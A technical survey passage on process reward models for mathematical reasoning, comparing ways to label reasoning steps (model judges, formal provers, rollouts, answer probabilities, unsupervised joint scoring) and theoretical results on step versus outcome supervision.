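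Labels from a model judge can only be as good as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed just 6.2% of the correct GSM8K chains in ProcessBench, so it would report an error in nearly all the sound solutions it labelled. The larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did better in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), with an F1 of 49.8 on the GSM8K portion, but it scored only 26.6 on Omni-MATH, so its labels were worst on the hardest problems. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger judge should do better at every level of difficulty. However, running the same judge again does not remove a mistake that comes from failing to understand the problem.

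Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that labels from a stronger model merely distil that model's abilities into the PRM. That may be fine for someone who wants a small PRM, and Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for their small ones. But someone supervising the strongest available model has no stronger model to provide the labels.

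*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) replaces the separate PRM with a general judge model that isn't trained on step labels. The step reward is the probability the judge gives that the step is correct. The judge must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the steps it rates at 0.8 are correct. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V4 has dropped scalar reward models and has the policy grade answers against a rubric.

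### Solvers and proof assistants

Of these labellers, only formal tools can guarantee a label, and only for steps written in a language they accept. Rollout labels have no such guarantee. Math-Shepherd, for example, only samples continuations and compares final answers, though Zheng and colleagues' survey of PRMs incorrectly describes it as validating steps with symbolic tools.

Kamoi and colleagues avoid translation altogether. Their method, FoVer, has a language model solve problems that are already in formal notation, and a solver or proof assistant then labels each step. They illustrate the check with a small logic problem. The premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the model has to decide whether C follows. It writes two steps:

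1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

To check a step, the solver looks for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. For step 1, this would require A true, B false and "A implies B" true, which is impossible, so the step is correct. For step 2, the solver finds such a case, with B true and C false, so the step is wrong. The model should have cited "B implies C". C does follow from the original premises, so a check of only the final answer would have accepted this solution.

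The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. The solver Z3 labelled 20,000 steps of formal logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle labelled 20,000 steps from proofs about GSM8K-level word problems. Labelling required no people or further model queries, although the model sometimes had to write several solutions before one had valid syntax.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether training on formal steps carries over to ordinary written reasoning, which is what most users need a PRM for. On ProcessBench, they measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Compared with using the same models as PRMs without training, training raised AUROC from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Best-of-7 accuracy, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, rose much less, from 53.0% to 54.7% with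 the Llama-based PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen-based one. On MATH alone, the Llama-based PRM did slightly worse than it did before training.

The other approach is to translate ordinary solutions step by step. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn each step into a statement in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The line before the step becomes the premise and the new line becomes the goal. For step 5 of the fraction problem, the statement would be "if 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14". A prover model then tries up to 16 times to prove the statement, and Lean checks each attempt. In the faulty chain, the goal would be 5x = 6x − 7, which cannot be proved from the premise.

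Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check (as with "Call the numerator x"), its translation into Lean failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. Lean 4 suits algebra and number theory, but geometry and combinatorics are harder to express in it. Liu and colleagues built a set of 30,809 statements from solutions to MATH problems, and fewer than 3% were about geometry. The prover succeeded on 72.3% of the geometry statements, compared with 81.2% of the whole set.

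When the prover finds no proof, the step may be wrong, the translation may be faulty, or the prover may have run out of attempts. An accepted proof covers only the statement in Lean. Step 2 of the fraction problem turns "7 less than 3 times its numerator" into 3x − 7. If the model had written 7 − 3x instead and the translator had copied the mistake into the premises, all the later algebra could still pass.

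Because of this noise, the system uses the four states to score whole solutions, not as step labels. A very small neural network turns the sequence of states into one score, which Liu and colleagues combine with the score from a PRM. They trained the network on about 2,000 solutions labelled by final answer. In best-of-5 on MATH-500 with solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, the formal score alone reached 55.1%, Math-Shepherd's PRM 58.1%, and the two together 60.0%. Combining that PRM with an ordinary ORM gave 59.6%, so using the formal score instead of the ORM gained only about two problems out of 500. With solutions from DeepSeek-Math, the PRM reached 52.4% when combined with the formal score and 50.1% when combined with the ORM.

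The checks took roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM. Liu and colleagues found that for a weak policy such as Llama 3.0 8B, it could be better to use that computing power to sample more solutions and rank them with a reward model that takes less compute.

### Labels from the probability of the answer

Two methods from 2026 read labels off the probabilities inside a language model, with no need for it to write anything out. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, keep the answer key but replace the rollouts. They measure how much a step raises the model's probability for the correct answer and compare this with the change for several wrong answers. For a problem q, a step s, the correct answer A and M wrong answers B₁, …, B_M, the reward is

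[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σ [log p(Bₘ | q, s) − log p(Bₘ | q)].

Suppose that in the fraction problem a model initially gives the correct answer, 14, and the only wrong answer considered, 7, a probability of 0.2 each. If the sound step 5 moves these to 0.6 and 0.05, the reward is log 3 − log 0.25, or about 2.5. If the faulty step 5 moves them to 0.1 and 0.6, the reward is log 0.5 − log 3, or about −1.8. Lee and colleagues average the reward over four wordings of the prompt, then rescale it to between 0 and 1 to use as a soft label. They use four wrong answers per problem, usually sampled from the model. When a problem is so easy that the model keeps answering correctly, they make up wrong answers, for instance by changing a sign.

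When Lee and colleagues used only the term for the correct answer, the PRM's AUROC was 0.419, which is worse than guessing. Adding the term for the wrong answers raised it to 0.765. They explain that a step can make the correct answer more likely without helping to rule out the wrong ones.

They labelled 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions this way and, for comparison, with eight rollouts per step. The new method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens. It also produced a better PRM, with an average ProcessBench F1 of 34.6 against 27.7. Part of that lead may come from a weak baseline, since the original Math-Shepherd PRM, a larger model trained on more data, averages 31.5. AUROC on the MATH portion was almost the same for both kinds of label, at 0.765 and 0.759.

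The rewards were noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model is still far from any answer. A mixed version therefore uses rollouts for the first step and probabilities for the rest. It raised the average F1 to 36.8 and still cut the time needed by 70%. Like rollouts, the method needs a known answer, but the answer must also be short enough for its probability to be meaningful. Lee and colleagues also left out extremely difficult problems, on which every step's reward fell to zero.

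### Training without an answer key

Gadetsky and colleagues remove the answer key as well. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that the model gives to each sign. The score for the claim that step j is the first error is

S(j) = log p(minus after step j) + Σ log p(plus after step t), summed over all t before j.

The score for "no error" is the sum over all steps. Suppose that in the faulty chain the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.95 after each of steps 1 to 4, 0.3 after step 5 and 0.9 after step 6. Then S(5) is −0.56 and the score for "no error" is −1.51, so step 5 is the better candidate.

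Used on one solution at a time, this is the model judge that answers through probabilities and whose F1 fell to 26.6 on Omni-MATH. The improvement comes from scoring many solutions together. Gadetsky and colleagues join the marked solutions into one long text, so that the earlier ones, with their signs, act as examples for judging the later ones. They then train a PRM, built on the same model, to choose error positions that give the whole batch a high score. The score could become very high when every solution in the batch had the same label, whether or not the labels were right, and they had to correct for this.

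The ProcessBench F1 scores from both papers are below. Only rows from the same paper are comparable, because Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on each dataset, while Gadetsky and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Paper | Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Eight rollouts per step | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
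| Lee and colleagues | Answer probabilities | 49.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Rollouts for step 1, then probabilities | 52.0 | 40.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | None (model judge, one solution at a time) | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | None (trained on joint scores) | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

Joint scoring helped most on the two olympiad-level sets, with gains of about 13 points. It still needs a base model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones and process a long batch at once. The method also relies slightly on human supervision, despite its name. Gadetsky and colleagues discarded the labels in PRM800K but trained on its solutions, most of which Lightman and colleagues had picked with PRMs trained on human labels.

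The source of the labels made almost no difference to accuracy in best-of-8 selection. Gadetsky and colleagues used each of ten PRMs to select among solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaged the accuracy over three benchmarks. Their unsupervised PRM reached 60.1%. Math-Shepherd's PRM and one trained on the human labels in PRM800K both reached 60.4%, and all ten fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%, so a better PRM could have scored well above these ten.

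## What a step score should measure, and the models that produce it

### Correctness, value and advantage

A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels and one trained on rollout labels both score each step between 0 and 1, but the first estimates whether the step is correct, while the second estimates value, the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A third target is the advantage, which is the value after a step minus the value before it. The success rates in this table are invented.

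| Step | Correct? | Success rate before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour in a strong partial solution | yes | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Good idea in a weak partial solution | yes | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Rewriting 2/5 as 4/10 | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Faulty expansion, 5x = 6x − 7 | no | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

The detour has a higher value than the good idea because of the steps before it, even though the detour itself made success slightly less likely. If both partial solutions are for the same problem and a search can continue only one, it should continue the one with the detour, at 0.55. Training should reward the good idea instead.

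Value and advantage both depend only on final answers, so neither can distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. If a policy correctly guesses "x = 14" without deriving it, the value rises to 1 and the step gets a large positive advantage.

When a training method adds up the step rewards, advantages give every successful chain from the same starting point the same total, however long it is. Suppose the value is 0.5 before the first step and then 0.6, 0.55, 0.8 and 1. The advantages are 0.1, −0.05, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, the final outcome minus the starting value. The values after the four steps add up to 2.95, and a harmless extra step at 0.8 would raise that total to 3.75, so a policy rewarded with values could increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps.

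### Progress under a prover

Value and advantage also depend on which policy completes the solution. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should measure progress, defined as the advantage under a separate policy, the prover, that completes the solution. If the policy being trained is its own prover, the extra reward adds nothing new, because standard reinforcement learning already encourages steps with a positive advantage under the current policy.

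The prover must also be able to tell good steps from bad ones. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any prefix and a very weak one fails from almost any prefix, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. One convenient prover is a best-of-K version of the policy, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability v, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)^K. This changes the first two advantages in the table above:

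| Prover | Detour (0.60 to 0.55) | Good idea (0.20 to 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Best-of-4 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the good idea stands out more than before. With 64, the prover nearly always succeeds with or without it.

Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress under a prover and added these predictions to the policy's own value estimates. They report that search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was over 6% higher than with an ORM, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. They also found that a weak prover could improve a stronger policy. Because these figures are all relative to an ORM, they don't show how much of the gain comes from using advantages and how much from scoring individual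 steps.

### A bound for outcome supervision

Computing advantages from rollouts requires only an answer key, which suggests that outcome labels already contain much of what step labels would add. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a version of this claim for training on a fixed dataset. The proof assumes that each step earns a hidden reward and that the learner sees only each chain's total. The learner fits step rewards whose totals match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses them in any algorithm that needs step rewards.

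Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted rewards predict for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring constants,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

- n is the number of chains in the data. Four times as many chains halve the error.
- H is the number of steps in a chain. To keep the error fixed, n must grow with H³, so chains twice as long need eight times the data.
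- |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Only its logarithm counts, so a million times as many candidates add about 14 to log(|R|/δ).
- C measures coverage, which is how well the data represent what π does. At each possible step, divide the probability that π reaches and takes it by the same probability for the policy that wrote the data. C is the largest of these ratios.

The amount of data needed to train with step rewards also grows with C, so if C is moderate, outcome supervision is harder only by a polynomial factor in H. Jia and colleagues conclude that any larger gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

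The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. If one step's reward is 0.3 too high and another's 0.3 too low, the total is still right. The proof relies on different chains passing through the same states. When many beginnings and endings meet at one state, their errors cancel in every combination only if all the beginnings are off by about the same amount and the endings by the opposite amount. The fitted rewards then also give nearly the right total for a new policy's chains that recombine these beginnings and endings.

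### Advantages as rewards, and how Q-values mislead

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy works as a process reward. Exact advantages and the true reward lead to the same best policy because their totals differ only by a constant, as in the sum above. If the learned advantages have a root-mean-square error e, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2H√C · e, plus any shortfall from the training algorithm itself. C must cover every policy that training might reach. The theorem describes only the final policy, so it doesn't conflict with Setlur and colleagues' finding that some provers help a policy learn faster than others.

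Q-values have no such guarantee. The Q-value of a step is the reward for the step plus the reward expected afterwards. When only the final answer is rewarded, the Q-value equals the value after the step. Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the first step is a choice between routes B and C and earns nothing. On route B, a good second step earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. On route C, a good second step earns 2/3 and a bad one earns 1/2. The reference policy, which supplies the Q-values and advantages, chooses B and always takes the bad second step.

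| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then the good step | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, then the good step | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding up Q-values makes route C look better because it counts the 1/2 expected from the second step twice, once in advance and again when that step earns its reward. The policy therefore gets a third less reward than it could have.

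Rollout labels estimate Q-values, so this objection is valid when a training method adds them up as rewards. It doesn't apply to choosing among finished solutions by their lowest step score, as Wang and colleagues did with Math-Shepherd's PRM.

### What the coverage assumption demands

Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a particular step at each of 20 points. It is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to write that whole chain. If different routes keep leading back to the same states, the ratio at any single step may still be only 2. This is why the bound uses coverage of steps instead of whole chains.

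In written reasoning, though, two chains that reach 5x = 6x − 14 in different ways are still in different states, because a prefix contains every earlier step. At step 20 the ratio is the full million, and the bound requires about a million times as much data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that step coverage essentially becomes chain coverage when a model simply appends tokens to its context. They suggest robotics as a setting where their bound is much tighter than earlier ones. For language models, the bound becomes useful only if the reward model can treat prefixes with the same mathematical content as the same state.

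The theorem recovers step rewards from their total, so it also does not address correctness in the sense of PRM800K. If the hidden reward were 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the total would be the number of correct steps, which no answer key provides. If the only true reward is for the right final answer, the theorem is about learning to get right answers, and a chain that reaches one by luck counts as a success.

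For learning while exploring, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs an amount of data polynomial in chain length and a related measure of coverage. But it also constructs a two-step problem with a d-dimensional reward function where outcome feedback requires a number of samples exponential in d, while step feedback requires roughly d²/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the policy may never gather the data that would correct the model, so its algorithm fits rewards and values together.

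### How outcome signals weaken with depth

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long chains. The analysis asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step t was good or bad. Each later step blurs the difference, because a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can recover. If at most a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed is at least

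n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²),

where Δ² is the size of the difference right after step t and ε is the error allowed in the test. The requirement grows exponentially with H − t, the number of steps still to come. For a given n, the furthest step back that outcomes can assess is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps from the end, which Emadi calls the critical horizon.

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data adds only 6.6 steps when η is 0.9. As a rough example, suppose a chain is either sound or flawed, and each step switches it from one to the other with probability 0.05. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81, and the horizon with the same data is about 55 steps.

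The two analyses are compatible. Coverage gets exponentially worse with depth, so Emadi places the deep chains outside the setting of Jia and colleagues. The analyses also address different questions. If a step has almost no effect on the outcome, misjudging it barely lowers final-answer accuracy, but it still matters to someone who wants the reasoning to be right.

The bound is probably too pessimistic for a reward model that takes the steps as input. It is based only on the outcomes that follow a step at one position, but a model can learn that "5x = 6x − 7" is a mistake from chains where it comes near the end, then detect it earlier in another chain. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues seems to have learned something like this, since its predictions mostly matched human step labels, though those chains were short.

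Emadi tested the decay only on synthetic chains. In one test with η = 0.7, accuracy fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, compared with a predicted limit of 26. The test confirms the mathematics but doesn't measure η for a language model, and the horizon depends heavily on that value.

In the GSM8K experiments, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between rollouts for the same problem and concluded that 16 rollouts carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems. Rollouts sampled independently from one prefix are independent once the prefix is fixed, so 16 of them give 16 independent observations of its value. But extra rollouts can't restore a difference in value that later steps have erased.

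Labelling every step may therefore be unnecessary. In the model, a check partway through a chain restarts the decay of information, and evenly spaced checks are best if every step loses information at the same rate. Emadi gives the example of a 50-stage manufacturing process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes. The horizon is about 48 stages, so a single check at the midpoint is enough.

### Step classifiers and Q-value ranking

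The standard PRM is a step classifier trained with one cross-entropy term per labelled step. This loss treats each prefix as a separate example, so it does not relate the score for step 5 to the score for step 4.

Li and Li (2025), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, train on the order of the steps instead. Their model, PQM, starts from the expectation that Q-values rise along the correct steps, as less work remains, and drop sharply at the first error. In a simplified form, the loss for a chain with k correct steps is

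−(1/k) Σₜ log [ exp(Qₜ) / ( Σ exp(Q_s) + Σ exp(Q_w + ζ) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the correct steps t, s runs over the correct steps up to and including t, and w runs over the wrong steps. The constant ζ sets how far below the correct steps the wrong ones should be.

Suppose PQM scores the four correct steps of the faulty chain at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and both later steps at −1, with ζ = 2. The loss term for step 4 is then 1.1. Scoring the two later steps at 1 instead would raise it to 2.0.

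Li and Li report that this loss gave 51.4% best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 39.8% for cross-entropy. The method still needs step labels to locate the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* argues that the method also treats every step after that error as wrong, although a later step may correct the mistake.

### Implicit rewards from an outcome-trained model

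Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. They define the reward for a whole solution y as r(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), the same form as DPO's implicit reward, and train σ(r(y)) with an ordinary ORM's cross-entropy loss to predict whether the final answer is correct.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the reward splits into one term per step:

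score of step t = β log( π_θ(step t | prefix) / π_ref(step t | prefix) ).

If β is 1 and training raises the probability of the sound step 5 from 0.6 to 0.9, the step scores log 1.5, or 0.41. If training lowers the probability of the faulty one from 0.3 to 0.05, that step scores −1.79.

The sum of these scores up to step t equals β log E[exp(r(y)/β)], where the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish the solution. This is a soft version of value, close to the average reward of the continuations when β is large and to the reward of the best one when β is small. Each step's score is the change in this quantity, so the scores behave like advantages.

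The identity follows from the definition of r, so it holds exactly even for an untrained π_θ. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's prediction of the outcome, but that prediction may be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues report that their model outperformed a baseline trained on rollout labels while using less than 1/38 of the baseline's training data. The loss also works with a single solution per problem, so training does not require matched pairs. The reinforcement learning method PRIME uses these implicit rewards during training.

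### Weakest-link credit assignment

The implicit reward adds up the step scores, so a wrong final answer pushes every step's score down equally, including the scores of the correct steps 1 to 4 in the faulty chain. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object to this and to rollout labels, which depend on what comes after a step. They want to penalize the step that is wrong. Their model predicts, for each prefix t, the probability pₜ that it contains an error. A chain contains an error if any of its prefixes does, so the obvious prediction for the whole chain is the highest pₜ.

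That approach failed when they tried it. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model learned to judge only that one, gave a trivial value to all the others and became an ORM. They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum that gives more weight to higher probabilities:

p(chain) = Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

A cross-entropy loss then compares p(chain) with the final-answer label. The temperature α controls how concentrated the weights are. The next table gives the prediction for the faulty chain when the model flags only the last prefix and when it flags every prefix from the first error onwards. The prediction should be 1 in both cases.

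| Pooling | Flags step 6 only | Flags steps 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Weighted sum, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Plain average | 0.17 | 0.33 |

With the maximum, the model gains nothing by flagging step 5, but with α = 0.3 it gains something. On this chain alone, it would gain even more by flagging all six steps. Chains with right answers prevent this because they contain sound early steps like steps 1 to 4, and the model is penalised for flagging those.

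Jia, Fang and colleagues therefore have to assume a limit on how much more often a sound prefix appears in failed chains than in successful ones. Under this assumption, they prove that only the true prefix labels minimise the expected loss when α is small enough. But as the table shows, a very small α brings back the problem with the maximum, so the best α in practice is a compromise.

The proof also assumes that a chain is labeled correct only if every step is correct. Labels based on final answers violate this assumption when a chain reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, which is common on hard problems.

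Jia, Fang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions but discarded the rollout labels. They report that both their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and their 3-billion-parameter Llama model were better at finding errors and at best-of-N selection than earlier PRMs trained on outcomes.

### Reasoning-state propagation

Under the weakest-link rule, a chain that contains an error remains wrong even if the model later notices and fixes it. Current reasoning models often do this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* makes room for such repairs and learns from step labels and outcome labels together. For each step, the model predicts a break probability bₜ, the chance that the step introduces an error into a sound solution, and a repair probability fₜ, the chance that it fixes an existing error. The probability gₜ that the current reasoning is sound is

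gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)fₜ, with g₀ = 1.

Suppose g is 0.95 after step 4. The faulty step 5 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, which lowers g to 0.10. If the next step corrects the expansion, with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.02, g rises to 0.91.

The loss has two cross-entropy terms. One compares gₜ with the human label at each labelled step, and the other compares g after the last step with the final outcome. Since the last g depends on all the earlier break and repair probabilities, the outcome term also trains the model's predictions for unlabelled steps.

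However, its influence weakens with distance. A change in the state after step t alters the final g by that change times the product of (1 − b − f) over all later steps. With b = 0.02 and f = 0.08, each step keeps 90% of the effect, so 12% remains after 20 steps. Emadi describes this decay, and step labels keep the early scores accurate.

Lucky chains are a problem here too. In the lucky chain, a second error at step 6 cancels the first, and training on the outcome label makes the model more likely to score that error as a repair. The researchers reduced this risk by taking outcome examples from a dataset that a model judge had filtered for confidence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled chains for every step-labelled one. They report average improvements over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter step classifier, of 5.6% in beam search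 (which builds solutions step by step and keeps the best partial ones) and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their model started from a newer base model, Qwen3, so some of the gain may be unrelated to break and repair probabilities.

### Verifiers that write a critique first

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict, whereas the other PRMs output a score directly. The probability of the verdict can serve as the score. The verifier is trained with the ordinary next-token loss on examples of good critiques. Researchers usually have a strong model write these critiques and keep only the ones whose verdicts match known step labels.

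Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe in *Process Reward Models That Think*, training ThinkPRM with about 1% of the step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM outperformed step classifiers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on a subset of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 4.5% on a subset of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A model that already reasons well apparently needs few examples to learn to check steps, and the skill carries over to subjects outside mathematics.

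GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also writes and runs code to check a step before judging it. The researchers trained it on about 23,000 examples from MATH. They report that the 7-billion-parameter version beat a 72-billion-parameter step classifier on ProcessBench when it sampled several critiques and combined their verdicts.

These gains require extra computation every time the verifier is used. A step classifier reads a finished solution once and generates no text. If a solution has 500 tokens and its critique has 1,000, checking the solution triples the number of tokens generated, and the policy could have written three times as many solutions with the same token budget. With eight critiques per solution, it could have written 17 times as many. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM beat a prompted model judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench when both had the same token budget.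 But both of those verifiers write critiques, so the result doesn't show whether it would have been better to use the tokens on more solutions and score them with a step classifier.

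## Errors in automatic step labels and how they are corrected

### Repaired steps and failed continuations

A rollout label records whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label (a false positive) if a later step in a rollout repairs it, and a correct step gets a bad label (a false negative) if every rollout from it goes wrong.

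A PRM trained on such labels learns both errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution that factorises 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave this incorrect step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

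With hard labels and eight rollouts, a wrong step that rollouts repair 10% of the time is labelled correct with probability 0.57, as calculated earlier. A correct step on a difficult problem is labelled wrong with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.17 when 20% of rollouts from it succeed. Using more rollouts raises the first probability and lowers the second.

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step passes | Right step fails |
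|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 41% |
| 8 | 57% | 17% |
| 16 | 81% | 3% |
| 32 | 97% | under 0.1% |

Extra rollouts remove the false negatives but add false positives, while requiring more successes does the opposite. If a step needs two successes out of eight, the wrong step passes only 19% of the time, but the right one fails 50% of the time. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried every threshold from one to seven successes out of eight on 3 million solutions. The PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so the paper recommends counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds.

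Soft labels don't solve this either, because they estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. On an easy problem, a strong model might recover from a wrong step 90% of the time, and that step would then get a much higher label than a correct step on a hard problem.

Small error rates also add up over long chains. If each label independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all the labels in a 20-step chain are correct with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice, errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, which would leave more chains without any errors but put several in the others.

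### How often rollout labels are wrong

Xie and colleagues generated rollouts with seven Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared the resulting hard labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. The rollout labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of the steps. The largest model did no better than the smallest (63.1% for the largest, 65.5% for the smallest), perhaps because a model that solves more problems also repairs more mistakes.

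People labelled 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, so if the test steps have the same mix, a program that approved every step would agree with people more often than the rollouts did. Some of the disagreement between rollouts and people must come from errors in the human labels, though. Math-Shepherd measured its 86% agreement on 160 steps from GSM8K problems, which are much easier.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions and compared the first step where all eight failed with the first error that people had marked. By their count, 51.8% of the solutions had noisy labels when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the rollouts, and 56.2% when Llama 3.1 8B did.

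Whether rollouts placed the first error too early or too late depended on how often the completer solved the problem, which Ding and colleagues measured with 16 attempts per problem. When few attempts succeeded, rollouts tended to place the error too early, because the model failed even from correct prefixes. When most succeeded, the Qwen model tended to place it too late. Llama's late placements were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. Labels were most accurate on problems the completer usually solved, and misplaced labels there were usually only a few steps off.

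### Rollouts, a judge and people

Zhang and colleagues trained four PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on different labels. Two used the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from eight rollouts per step and the other with labels from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other two used the public Math-Shepherd and PRM800K datasets. In the best-of-8 test, each PRM chose among eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks.

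| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority voting | – | – | 66.2% |

On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best PRM with the least data. The differences were largest on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels passed 41.3% of the correct chains and found 12.7% of the errors, while the one trained on human labels passed 87.3% and found 35.7%. A PRM that rejects sound steps because it was trained on false negatives scores badly on both measures, since flagging a step before the real error counts as a miss.

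The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd was instead too lenient. It passed 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench chains but found only 7.4% of the errors. The same labelling method can therefore produce a PRM that is too strict or too lenient, depending on the solutions and the completer.

Only the judge and the new rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them is the comparison in the table that best isolates the effect of the labelling method. PRM800K also differs in where its solutions came from and how the OpenAI team chose them, which may explain part of its lead.

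### Why best-of-N reverses the order

The last three PRMs rank in the reverse order in best-of-8. A PRM trained on rollout labels learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, which is close to what best-of-N measures, since it checks only final answers.

A PRM that is good at finding errors is at a disadvantage when a chain reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Suppose the candidates for the fraction problem include the lucky chain and another chain whose answer is wrong but whose error is too subtle for the PRM to detect. A PRM that detects the error in the lucky chain will select the other chain and lose the point. ProcessBench has 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

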